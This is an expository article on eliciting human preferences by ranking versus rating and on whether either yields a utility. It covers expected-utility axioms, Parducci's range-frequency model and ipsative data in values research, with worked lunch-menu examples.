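# Ranking versus rating: how to elicit human preferences, and whether either measures a utility

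## Ranking, rating and the meanings of utility

Preference elicitation is the practice of asking people what they value and turning their answers into data. Psychologists use it to study attitudes, economists to predict demand, health researchers to compare treatments, and AI developers to train models towards outputs that people like. Most methods are forms of either ranking, which yields an order of items, or rating, which gives each item its own score on a graded scale. The two often give different results for the same person. Researchers disagree about which result to trust and whether either one measures a utility, meaning a number assigned to each option to represent the person's preferences.

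### Five ways to ask about lunch

Suppose a canteen wants to know what one customer, Maria, thinks of five lunches: soup, salad, curry, pizza and a cheese sandwich.

In a full ranking, she puts all five in one of 120 possible orders. Hers is curry, pizza, soup, sandwich, salad. We can't tell from this whether she prefers curry to pizza slightly or strongly, or whether she likes any of the five, since a person who hates everything on the menu can still rank it.

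Paired comparison breaks the task into choices between two items. Five lunches make ten pairs, and n items make n(n−1)/2, so Maria would need to answer 1,225 questions to compare every pair in a list of fifty. Each question is easy, but her answers may form a cycle, such as pizza over curry, curry over soup, and soup over pizza. The format of a full ranking rules out such cycles. Repeating the same pairs also shows how often one item is chosen over another. The Bradley-Terry model converts these frequencies into scores by assuming that the chance of choosing one item over another depends on the difference between their hidden scores.

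A best-worst question shows several items and asks only which is best and which is worst. If Maria sees five dishes and names curry as best and salad as worst, her two answers settle seven of the ten pairs and leave the order of the middle three dishes open.

On a 1-to-7 rating scale, Maria gives each lunch a number from 1 for "dislike strongly" to 7 for "like strongly". She might give curry 7, pizza 6, soup 6, the sandwich 3 and salad 2. She can tie two lunches, leave a wide gap between two others, and rate a lunch as bad. A visual analogue scale produces fewer ties because it replaces the seven numbers with a continuous line, with ends labelled, for example, "worst lunch imaginable" and "best lunch imaginable". She marks a point for each lunch and the researcher measures how far along the line it falls, perhaps 88 for curry, 81 for pizza and 79 for soup.

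We can turn Maria's scores into an order, possibly with ties, but recovering scores from her order requires added assumptions. This gives rating an advantage only if the gaps between her scores mean something, and the fact that she wrote down numbers doesn't guarantee that they do.

### What the numbers can carry

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. Rast (2024) writes in *Does “Better Than” Have a Common Scale?* that a scale is more informative if it allows fewer such changes.

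Only the order of the scores matters on an ordinal scale, so any increasing transformation is harmless. One can square positive scores, or stretch the top of the scale and squeeze the bottom, as long as larger numbers stay larger.

On an interval scale, only the unit and zero point can be changed, so a new score v must equal a·u + b, where u is the old score and a is positive. Temperature is the usual example. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so calling the second "twice as hot" depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. Evenly spaced temperatures stay evenly spaced, as when 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit.

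On a ratio scale the zero is also fixed, so only the unit can change (v = a·u). If John is 1.18 times as tall as Mary in inches, he is 1.18 times as tall in centimetres. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal because they represent the size of differences. The interval scale matters most for preferences.

The distinction affects even simple averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two pairs of ordinal numbers, 2 and 4 against 0 and 5, whose averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four numbers in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second pair now has the higher average. The entry uses the example to warn against computing the value of gambles from ordinal numbers, but the arithmetic also applies to a canteen that averages its customers' ratings. Anyone who reports a mean rating assumes that the step from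 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 6 to 7.

### Utility as a label for an order

In the weakest sense of the term, a utility function assigns numbers to options to record how a person ranks them. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she ranks curry at least as high as pizza, and pizza at least as high as soup, she ranks curry at least as high as soup). Only the order of the numbers matters. In an example from the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk has utilities 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 0 and −8.

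Whether we can assume that preferences are complete depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a preference is just a disposition to choose, anyone who has to choose has complete preferences. But a person may have no preference between two things if having one means judging that one is better than the other, because they may not have made that judgement. A paired comparison with no "don't know" button will collect an answer even from someone who hasn't.

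### Utility as a summary of choices among gambles

Choices that involve chance can reveal more than the order of someone's preferences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed using them this way in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out a simpler version in 1944. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. In a procedure called the standard gamble, a researcher offers her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. The researcher adjusts the probability until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

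The procedure makes sense only for a person who values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which a person can count as doing so. There are four axioms:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity.** Her comparisons of gambles form a consistent order.
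- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better. If Maria prefers curry to pizza, she must prefer a coin toss between curry and soup to a coin toss between pizza and soup.

A further technical assumption is that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries is worth the same as a single lottery with the same final chances. A person's preferences satisfy all these assumptions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

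People violate the independence axiom in a well-documented way. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the problem in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version with a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, the choice becomes a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 or a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many of the same people prefer the chance of $2,500. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both choices. A standard gamble will still produce a number for such a person, but the theorem no longer establishes what that number represents.

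### A worked example

If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the utilities (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) both describe her order of preference. If we only ask her which of two things she would rather have, her answers can't distinguish between these two sets of utilities.

Both sets of utilities fit her ranking, but they imply different preferences between B for certain and an even gamble between A and C. With (3, 2, 1), the gamble has an expected utility of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as B, so she is indifferent. With (100, 2, 1), the gamble has an expected utility of (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, compared with 2 for B, so she takes the gamble.

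A standard gamble would show which set of utilities is hers. She is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) = u(B). This p is 1/2 for (3, 2, 1) and 1/99, or about one per cent, for (100, 2, 1). Changing the zero and unit of the scale does not change p. Multiplying 3, 2 and 1 by ten and adding five gives 35, 25 and 15, and an even gamble between A and C is still worth the same as B.

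An interval scale is enough for comparing options by expected utility, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* maintains. Rast doubts that it is quite enough and thinks a ratio scale is generally more adequate. An outcome with utility 0 contributes nothing to an expected value at any probability, but if the 0 is relabelled as 32, the outcome contributes 3.2 at a probability of 0.1 and 22.4 at a probability of 0.7. These products are only parts of an expected utility, however. Each option's probabilities add up to one, so raising every outcome's utility by 32 raises every option's expected utility by 32 and leaves their order unchanged.

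### Utility as felt strength of preference

A third meaning of utility, probably the one a newcomer would expect, is strength of preference, such as how much more Maria likes curry than pizza. This can be elicited without gambles, by asking her directly whether her preference for curry over pizza is greater than her preference for soup over a sandwich. The mathematician Franz Alt showed in 1936 that if such comparisons obey suitable axioms, they too yield a cardinal utility.

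Choices among gambles do not by themselves show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. If she prefers an even gamble between A and C to B for certain, then ½u(A) + ½u(C) > u(B), which rearranges to u(A) − u(B) > u(B) − u(C). Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, explains why, during the "measurability controversy" of the 1950s, most economists came to reject the inference that she prefers A to B more strongly than she prefers B to C. The function u is constructed only to represent her choices among gambles. Any conclusion about intensity requires an axiom linking differences in u to strength of preference, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms include none.

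Maria can supply a counterexample. Suppose she feels that the step from soup up to pizza is exactly as large as the step from pizza up to curry, so that pizza lies at 0.5 between soup at 0 and curry at 1. She also dislikes uncertainty about her lunch, and would give up a guaranteed pizza for a gamble between curry and soup only if the chance of curry were at least 75 per cent. Her gamble-based utility for pizza is then 0.75. These preferences are consistent. *The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* proves that, where both utilities exist, one is an increasing function of the other, but the function need not be a straight line. The two therefore always rank options in the same order, but may disagree about the relative sizes of the differences between them.

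Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, add that even the gamble-based numbers are cardinal only relative to the expected-utility formula. A person's choices determine only how they rank gambles, so replacing each gamble's expected utility with its exponential would describe the same preferences equally well.

Not everyone accepts the separation. The economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to connect expected utility with utilitarian ethics, took the numbers derived from gambles to represent true differences in strength of preference. But Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's warning against confusing them with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and Kenneth Arrow's verdict that cardinal utility under certainty is "a meaningless concept". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still introduces the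 lottery method as a way to find strength of preference. According to Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, there is still no consensus on whether a utility function expresses how intensely someone desires an outcome.

None of the three senses of utility allows comparisons between people without further assumptions. Two customers may give identical answers to every standard gamble and still differ greatly in how much lunch matters to them.

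### From cardinal to ordinal and partly back

Moscati, in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, argues that the economists of the 1870s wanted a unit of utility that would let them express ratios, as units of length do. This is a stronger requirement than the cardinal utility that textbook histories attribute to them. They never found such a unit. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto began to show that the theory of consumer demand did not need one, and by 1939 John Hicks had rebuilt that theory on orderings alone.

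Baccelli and Mongin split the resulting doctrine, ordinalism, into three claims that can be held separately: that utility merely represents preferences, that preferences merely order options, and that choices reveal nothing except this order. In 1934 Oskar Lange took up a passing remark of Pareto's and assumed that people can compare differences between options as well as the options themselves. R. G. D. Allen replied the next year that acts of choice could never reveal such comparisons, and that only introspection, or questioning others about their experience, could support them. By Allen's standard, a paired comparison is the same kind of evidence as a purchase, while a 1-to-7 rating is a report of introspection. Much of economists' suspicion of rating scales goes back to this argument.

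Von Neumann and Morgenstern then reintroduced cardinal utility, deriving it from choices. Paul Samuelson, at first a severe critic, accepted their approach in the early 1950s, and laboratory attempts to measure people's utility for money followed. *Expected utility theory and experimental utility measurement, 1950–1985* (Moscati, 2017) traces a shift from confidence to scepticism. *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account* (Herfeld) relates that this was partly because the utilities turned out to depend on the method used to obtain them. The idea that people can rank intensities persisted, and Gerasimou finds it used, often implicitly, in fields from welfare economics to voting and market design.

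### Three questions to ask of any method

People who argue over ranking and rating often conflate questions that need different evidence. One is whether a method is repeatable. If Maria rates soup 6 on Monday and 3 on Thursday, though her tastes haven't changed, we can learn little from either rating alone.

Ratings can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on irrelevant features of the task. Maria may rate soup 6 every time she sees the canteen's usual menu and 4 every time the menu also lists lobster. This would be an example of the range-frequency effect, the shift in an item's score caused by how widely the other items in the set are spread and how tightly they cluster. Which features count as irrelevant depends on the purpose of the ratings. The presence of lobster is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how good soup is, but relevant to someone who wants to know what Maria will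 order.

A method can give repeatable answers that irrelevant features don't affect and still not measure anything that exists apart from the task. A customer who has never thought about these lunches might decide, on reading the form, to rank them by price, and might do the same each time, whatever the wording or menu. Her answers would be stable even though she had no preference among the lunches until someone asked. Conversely, a person with firm, long-standing tastes who marks a line carelessly will give inconsistent answers.

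## The case for ranking

Some advocates of ranking argue that it is safer to ask people for an order than for scores, because the order is generally more stable. Adding lobster to a menu, for example, may lower a diner's score for soup but still leave soup ahead of the sandwich. Others follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who thought that values affect what people do only through comparison with other values, so a ranking would be the right thing to collect even if rating scales worked perfectly.

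### Values in competition

In the early 1970s Rokeach asked people to rank eighteen values, including freedom, equality and a comfortable life, by how important each was to them. Hardly anyone is against freedom or equality, so a person's attachment to either one shows when they have to choose between the two, as when a law would make incomes more equal by restricting what people may do with their property. Rokeach and the sociologist Sandra Ball-Rokeach later defended the method, arguing that a value guides conduct when a person puts it ahead of a conflicting one, and that a questionnaire should therefore make respondents choose.

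A rating scale lets respondents avoid choosing between values. Most people approve of everything on the list, so their scores bunch near the top. Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach also thought that ratings invite socially approved answers, since respondents can give full marks to everything they are supposed to admire. In a ranking, moving one value up pushes another down. Someone eager to make a good impression can still put the most respectable value first, but can't do the same for all eighteen values.

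The political scientist William Jacoby revived the argument in *Measuring Value Choices* (2011). He writes that "it is each person's rank-ordered array of values that is theoretically important", not the person's feelings about any single value. He adds that bunched scores leave ties between values, and that people differ in how they translate their feelings into points on a scale.

Jacoby favors ranking, but he also points out that a respondent who is torn between two values, or doesn't care about either, will still produce a complete ranking. He therefore tested whether people have an order in mind before anyone asks for it. In his model, a person choosing between two values compares their importance, with random error in the judgment of each. Someone who holds one value to be more important should choose it most of the time when the same pair comes up repeatedly; otherwise the choices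 will be haphazard.

The data came from a survey of 1,000 American adults around the 2006 midterm elections. Before the vote, respondents saw ten screens, each showing three of five values (freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality), and picked the most and least important of the three. Each pair of values appeared on three screens. Among the 812 people who completed all ten screens, 83.5 per cent made the same choice all three times on at least five of the ten pairs. A person answering at random would do so on two or three pairs on average. Jacoby took the value each person chose more often in each pair, and found that these choices formed a complete order for just under 70 per cent of respondents. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a complete order about 12 per cent of the time, but the right benchmark is somewhat higher because nobody can give circular answers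 within a single screen.

After the election, 652 people ranked the five values directly. The median correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical orders. For about 12 per cent of people the correlation was negative, which Jacoby attributes mostly to measurement error rather than to people changing their minds. Most of these respondents therefore seem to have had at least a rough order to report, but a sizeable minority may have supplied one because the form required it. These results don't address the separate dispute over whether rankings or ratings better predict people's attitudes.

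### Scores that shift and orders that stay

One can reject Rokeach's theory of values and still distrust scores. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) reviews studies in which the numbers printed on a scale affected how people used it. In one study, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its ends were −5 and +5 than when they were 0 and 10, although the verbal labels were the same.

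People also differ in how generously they score. *Rating by Ranking* (O'Neill, Delany and Mac Namee, 2017) illustrates this with a severe rater and a lenient one. The lenient rater scores each of seven items two to four points higher, but the two raters' rankings never differ by more than one place. The researchers then converted each person's scores into ranks in four existing collections of ratings, covering jokes, videos, films and recorded speech. Agreement between raters rose in all four. For films it rose from 0.21 to 0.30, on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but for jokes and videos it remained below 0.07.

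However, the participants in that study only gave ratings, from which the ranks were derived. The result is a reason to use only the order of people's scores, which a researcher can do without changing the questionnaire. Asking for a ranking directly has the further advantage of preventing ties.

The same reasoning applies to the influence of the item set. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) write the rating of item i in set k as Jₖ(sᵢ). The subjective value sᵢ is what the item is worth to the person, whatever else is in the set. The function Jₖ turns values into ratings and changes from set to set. If each function is increasing, a more valuable item always gets a higher rating than a less valuable one in the same set. The ratings therefore put the items in each set in order of value, however much they change from one set to another. This invariance argument for trusting order doesn't require knowing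 what the functions are.

### The range-frequency model

The psychologist Allen Parducci developed an influential account of these functions from the 1960s onwards. In his range-frequency model, a rating is a compromise between two tendencies. People divide the span between the worst and the best item into equal parts, and they also try to use every part of the scale equally often. The formula, as *Being paid relatively well most of the time* gives it, is

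J = wR + (1 − w)F

where J is the predicted rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The range term R is the item's position between the extremes of the set:

R = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

The frequency term F depends only on the item's rank. Counting from 1 for the lowest of N items,

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. If w is 1, only the item's position in the range matters, and if w is 0, only its rank does.

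The model preserves order within a set. If one item is worth more than another, it is further along the range, so its R is larger, and it has a higher rank, so its F is larger too. The weighted average of R and F is therefore also larger, whatever the weight. On a seven-point scale, rounding may tie the two items, but it can't put the worse one ahead.

The conclusion doesn't depend on Parducci's formula either. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* describes an alternative, adaptation theory, in which people judge each thing against the average of what they have met before, so a higher average lowers the rating of everything that follows. But as long as better items get better ratings against any given average, their order stays the same here too.

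### A worked example

Suppose two menus share five lunches, worth 0, 30, 50, 70 and 100 to a customer. Menu A adds four good ones, worth 80, 85, 90 and 95. Menu B adds four poor ones, worth 5, 10, 15 and 20. Both menus run from 0 to 100, so each shared lunch has the same R on both. The middling lunches, worth 30, 50 and 70, differ in F because the lunches added to menu A all rank above them and those added to menu B all rank below. With w = 0.5 and the ratings multiplied by 100, these three lunches score as follows.

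| Worth | R | F on menu A | Score on menu A | F on menu B | Score on menu B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 21.25 | 0.625 | 46.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 37.50 | 0.750 | 62.50 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 53.75 | 0.875 | 78.75 |

The scores put the lunches in the right order within each menu, but not across menus. The lunch worth 50 scores 62.5 on menu B, while the lunch worth 70 scores 53.75 on menu A. A canteen that tested half its dishes on each menu and kept those with the highest scores would favor the lunch worth 50 over the one worth 70.

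The sizes of the gaps are also unreliable. On menu A, the step from the lunch worth 0 to the one worth 30 takes up 21.25 points of the scale, while the step from 70 to 100 takes up 46.25, even though both steps are equal in worth. On menu B, the two figures are reversed. This happens because people spread their scores out wherever the items are crowded.

Ranks make the problem of comparing across menus worse. A rank is the F term on its own, so the lunch worth 50 on menu B scores 0.75 while the lunch worth 70 on menu A scores 0.375. To find out which of the two the customer prefers, someone has to show her both at once. The invariance argument applies only to the order of items that a person has judged together, so a researcher who averages people's ranks from different sets can't rely on it.

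### Injuries, waiting times and health

Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee (2001), in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, looked for this effect in judgements of road injuries. Respondents ranked nine descriptions by how bad they were, then scored them on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome, or death, to 100 for normal health. The list had two versions, both containing normal health, death and the same three injuries. Of the other four descriptions, three were minor injuries with no permanent effects in one version, and three were permanently disfiguring or disabling in the other.

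The three injuries that appeared in both sets scored lower among the minor injuries than among the severe ones, just as the lunches scored lower on the better menu. The order of the three injuries didn't change. The invariance argument predicts this, but the test is weak because three injuries give only three pairs to compare. People also ranked the injuries before scoring them, so they may have deliberately kept their scores consistent with their rankings.

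Other health research has found scores shifting in the same direction. In *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales*, Krabbe and colleagues had 112 respondents place cards describing health states along a visual analogue scale. According to *Reference bias* (McPhail, Beller and Haines, 2010), moderate states scored lower alongside milder ones and higher alongside more severe ones.

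These experiments can't separate the effect of range from the effect of rank, but an experiment on student satisfaction does. Brown, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?*, asked students how far they would agree that feedback was prompt if it took a given number of days. Two groups saw different lists of eleven waiting times, both running from 9 to 63 days. In one list most of the times were near the middle, so 23 days was the second shortest. In the other they clustered towards the ends, so 23 days was the fifth shortest. Both lists had the same extremes, so R was the same for 23 days, and any difference in how the groups rated it had to come from rank.

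Students were less dissatisfied with a 23-day wait in the first list, where it was the second shortest, than in the second list. They were more dissatisfied with a 49-day wait in the first list, where it was the second longest, than in the second, where it was the fifth longest. With w = 0.5, the range-frequency model would put the two waits at 18 and 82 on a scale of slowness in the first list, and at 33 and 67 in the second. The 26-day difference takes up almost twice as much of the scale in the first list, but 23 days is the better wait in both.

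Brown and colleagues list many other judgements that fit the model, including the sweetness of drinks, the attractiveness of faces, the fairness of wages and the morality of actions. Psychologists still use it. In *Early impressions count*, Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026) use it to study how few examples people need before they can sort things into categories. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports something similar in models' ratings of gains and losses, which followed a curve when the outcomes were presented one at a time and were closer to a straight line when they were presented together, as the theory predicts.

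People can be influenced by alternatives they haven't been shown. In their second experiment, Brown and colleagues asked students how long they believed feedback took at other universities. The answers varied widely, and students' satisfaction depended on where they thought their own wait ranked among everyone else's. So two students with the same wait could give different ratings because they imagined different alternatives.

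McPhail and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own health can be influenced in the same way. They asked 151 older hospital patients to rate their health out of 100, then had them read short descriptions of extremely good and extremely poor health, and asked again a few minutes later. 70 per cent changed their rating by at least five points, some upwards and some downwards, with an average rise of 4.5. Every patient read the descriptions, so we don't know how many would have changed their rating that much just from being asked again. Still, about half said that when they first used the scale, which had "best imaginable health" at the top, they hadn't thought about what that would be like.

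Ranking does not easily help these patients, because a person judging a single thing has nothing to rank. A doctor could check for improvement by asking a patient to compare this month with last month, but the patient would have to remember last month accurately.

### Repairing the scores

If the distortion follows a known formula, one can also try to reverse it. Rearranging Parducci's equation gives

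R = (J − (1 − w)F) / w

For the lunch worth 50, this is (0.375 − 0.125)/0.5 on menu A and (0.625 − 0.375)/0.5 on menu B, both of which equal the true position, 0.5. In *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations*, Parkin and Devlin (2004) rely mainly on this correction to answer economists who reject rating scales because of set effects. They report that in 1998 Schwartz applied a correction of this kind to an earlier set of health ratings, using each item's score, its rank, and the highest and lowest scores, and that the inconsistencies disappeared.

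According to Parkin and Devlin, the injury scores gave the same result. Robinson and colleagues are more guarded and conclude that the model "may provide a means of correcting" the scores. They also found no stable relationship between the corrected scores and the utilities that people's standard gambles implied, so removing the effect of the set from the scores did not turn them into those utilities.

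Where the correction works, it weakens the invariance argument for ranking, because the researcher recovers the spacing between items as well as their order. But it requires knowing which items the person had in mind and how much weight they gave to rank. An experimenter who supplies the list knows the items and can estimate the weight, but a university reading its satisfaction survey knows neither. Even a perfect correction recovers only R, an item's position between the worst and best items in its set, so sets with different extremes remain hard to compare. Someone who needs only the order of items within a set doesn't need the correction.

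### One worth and an increasing function

The invariance argument assumes that each item has a single worth to the person, which doesn't change with the set, and that the distortion is an increasing function of that worth.

A rater's bias can change the order of the items, although O'Neill and colleagues assume that it doesn't. One of the biases in their own simulation can do this. To imitate people who favour the middle of the scale, they add an amount to scores below the midpoint and subtract the same amount from scores above it. If the amount is 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, items that deserve 4 and 6 receive 5.5 and 4.5, which reverses their order. A weaker pull towards the middle would have preserved it.

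The assumption of a single worth is harder to accept, because most things people care about have several attributes. Suppose a teacher compares two students by taking the position of each exam mark within the class's range for that exam and adding the positions together. Ann has 80 in maths and 40 in history, and Ben has 50 and 60. If the class's marks run from 40 to 90 in maths and from 30 to 80 in history, Ann gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and Ben gets 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Then another student joins the class with 0 in maths and 30 in history. The maths marks now run from 0 to 90, so the difference between Ann's and Ben's maths marks shrinks to a third of the range. Ann now has 0.89 + 0.2 = 1.09 and Ben has 0.56 + 0.6 = 1.16, so Ben is ahead.

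The newcomer changed nothing about either student, and the teacher kept the order of marks on each exam. The order of the students changed because adding the newcomer altered how much a point in maths counted relative to a point in history. The invariance argument does not rule this out, and it happens with real choices. In one experiment, most people ranked a lottery above a certain sum of money in one set of options and below the same sum in another.

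## The case for rating

Advocates of rating can accept that scores shift with the item set and still object to asking for a ranking instead. A person who ranks a list has to separate items she values equally, can't show that she is against some of them, and can't move one up without moving another down. Advocates also argue that we can learn more than order from people's scores, even when they use the scale differently.

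### Ties, long lists and unwanted values

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) built on Rokeach's work but replaced ranking with rating. Respondents rated how important each of 56 values was as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 ("of supreme importance") through 0 ("not important") to −1 ("opposed to my values"). He reports answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries.

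Schwartz favoured rating partly because comparing every pair in a list of 56 values would take 1,540 questions. He also wanted colleagues abroad to be able to add local values, which he thought would not affect the ratings of the others. However, a new item may shift the other ratings because of the range-frequency effect. But in a ranking, a new item ranked first always moves every other item down a place.

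He also wanted to allow ties. Some respondents care equally about two values, and others have never compared the two because one is a personal goal, such as health, and the other a social one, such as social order. A researcher could allow ties in a ranking too, but respondents could then avoid choosing between values, which Rokeach wanted to prevent.

The scale includes −1 because people in one culture may reject values that people in another pursue. A ranking puts a rejected value at the bottom, where it looks the same as a value the person likes slightly less than the rest. A line across the ranking could separate wanted from unwanted values, but drawing it is already a crude form of rating.

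Schwartz's last reason contradicts Rokeach's theory. Schwartz thought that people are only loosely aware of conflicts between their values when they choose what to do. Someone who stays late at work may be thinking about the deadline and not about family life at all. If so, a questionnaire that makes her choose between ambition and family requires a judgement she rarely makes. Whether ratings therefore predict behaviour better has to be tested.

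Some evidence suggests that people find forced comparisons unnatural. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces*, Nobarany, Oram and colleagues had 16 people each judge 20 films with four interfaces. Two used ten stars, and one of these showed, beside each number of stars, a film the person had already rated. In the third, people chose between two films at a time, and in the fourth they dragged films into an ordered list.

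Several participants struggled with pairs they thought incomparable. "One is funny, one has a great story," one said. Some admitted to choosing arbitrarily. The paired interface placed each new film through a series of comparisons, each of which ruled out part of the existing list, so one arbitrary answer could put the film in the wrong place and cause later films to be misplaced too. Nobarany and colleagues suggest that people may have only a partial order in mind, in which some pairs have no order. This fits Jacoby's survey, in which some respondents' choices didn't form a complete order.

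Ten of the 16 participants liked the star ratings with examples best, three preferred the paired choices, two the list and one the plain stars. But the sample was small, the ranking interfaces were unfinished, and everyone was used to star ratings. Six people found the paired choices the least demanding of the four interfaces. The favourite interface also encouraged comparison by showing other films, so people seem to have liked being able to compare films without having to.

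Ratings don't record incomparability either. If someone gives a comedy 7 stars and a drama 8, the data record a preference for the drama, even if she has no view about which is better. She doesn't have to compare the two directly when she rates them, but a researcher who sorts her scores will still get a complete order, with ties.

### Scores with a fixed total

A more technical objection to ranking is that it can hide differences between people. Raymond Cattell coined the term "ipsative" in 1944, from the Latin for "self", for measurements that have meaning only relative to the person they come from. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would love any of them and the other dreads all three. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, defines data as ipsative when each person's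 scores add up to the same constant. Full rankings always meet this definition. If first place gets three points, second gets two and third gets one, everybody's total is six.

Ranking creates negative correlations between items because each person's rank points add up to the same total. Suppose six people rate the importance of family, friends and work from 1 to 7, and we convert each person's ratings into rank points.

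| Person | Family | Friends | Work | Rank points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1, 2, 3 |

The last three people rate everything higher than the first three do, so in the ratings, someone who values family highly also tends to value friends and work highly. The correlation between any two items is 0.79 in the ratings but −0.5 in the rank points. A researcher with only the rankings might conclude that caring more about family makes people care less about friends.

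The −0.5 follows from the fixed total. If each item's points have variance v and any two items have covariance c, the variance of the three-item total is 3v + 6c. Since the total never varies, this must equal zero, so c = −v/2 and the correlation, c/v, is −1/2. Random rankings would produce the same figure on average. For k items the average correlation is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five values but only −0.06 for Rokeach's eighteen, so this distortion is serious mainly in short lists.

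Another distortion doesn't fade. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* points out that the covariances between ipsative scores and any outside measure sum to zero. Suppose that people who volunteer more care more about family, friends and work alike. Rank points can't show this, because if the points for family rise with volunteering, the points for something else have to fall.

Schwartz had reason to worry about such artefacts. His theory predicts which values go together and which conflict. For example, people who value helping others should tend to value conformity too, and to care less about personal success. He tested the theory with correlations, and ranking would have biased them because placing one value higher forces others lower. Rokeach could answer that he set out to measure competition between values. That is a fair reply if the question is what one person puts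 first, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know which of two people cares more about equality.

Psychologists who design personality tests have a different reply. They often ask people to choose between statements about different traits, to make flattering answers harder to give. *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires* attributes ipsative scores to poor modelling of these choices, not to the choices themselves. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2013), in *How IRT can solve problems of ipsative data in forced-choice questionnaires*, propose using a statistical model to infer hidden trait levels from the choices instead of adding up points.

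Such a model can work because some statements express a trait more strongly than others. Suppose a person's choice between two statements depends on 2S − D, where S is how sociable she is and D is how diligent. Raising both traits by one point raises 2S − D by one, so her choices carry some information about her overall level. But a ranking of family, friends and work contains each item once and depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same amount to all three leaves the ranking unchanged, so no model can use the rankings alone to tell Abdi's two people apart.

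*It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with matching rating and forced-choice tests, found lower correlations between traits in the forced-choice tests, but the degree of ipsativity varied considerably.

### Caring more or just scoring higher

The ratings in the table are better than the rank points only if the last three people really care more about everything. They may just tend to write down big numbers. When Nobarany and colleagues interviewed seven people about rating things online, participants disagreed about what each number of stars meant, and one avoided the top score because "there can always be a better one".

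Comparisons remove any uniform bias of this kind, as *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* points out, because nobody can put everything first. To address this bias in ratings, Schwartz had respondents begin by choosing and rating their most and least important values, which gives them a sense of how much of the scale they will need. This makes a person's own scores more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that one person's 6 means the same as another's.

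A common further step is to subtract each person's average from all of their scores. In the table, this turns every person's ratings into some arrangement of 1, 0 and −1, which are the rank points minus two. The correlations fall from 0.79 to −0.5. Centring the scores removes generosity and genuine enthusiasm together, and makes the ratings ipsative. (Unlike ranks, centred ratings do keep the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's items.)

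In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz’s Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere had 202 Australians rate Schwartz's values and 404 others answer best-worst questions about them. The average ratings were close together, with four of the ten types of value tied at 4.36, and the questionnaire with ratings took twelve minutes longer. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten types in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The order of the values around the circle correlated at 0.99 with his prediction in the best-worst data and at 0.73 in the ratings.

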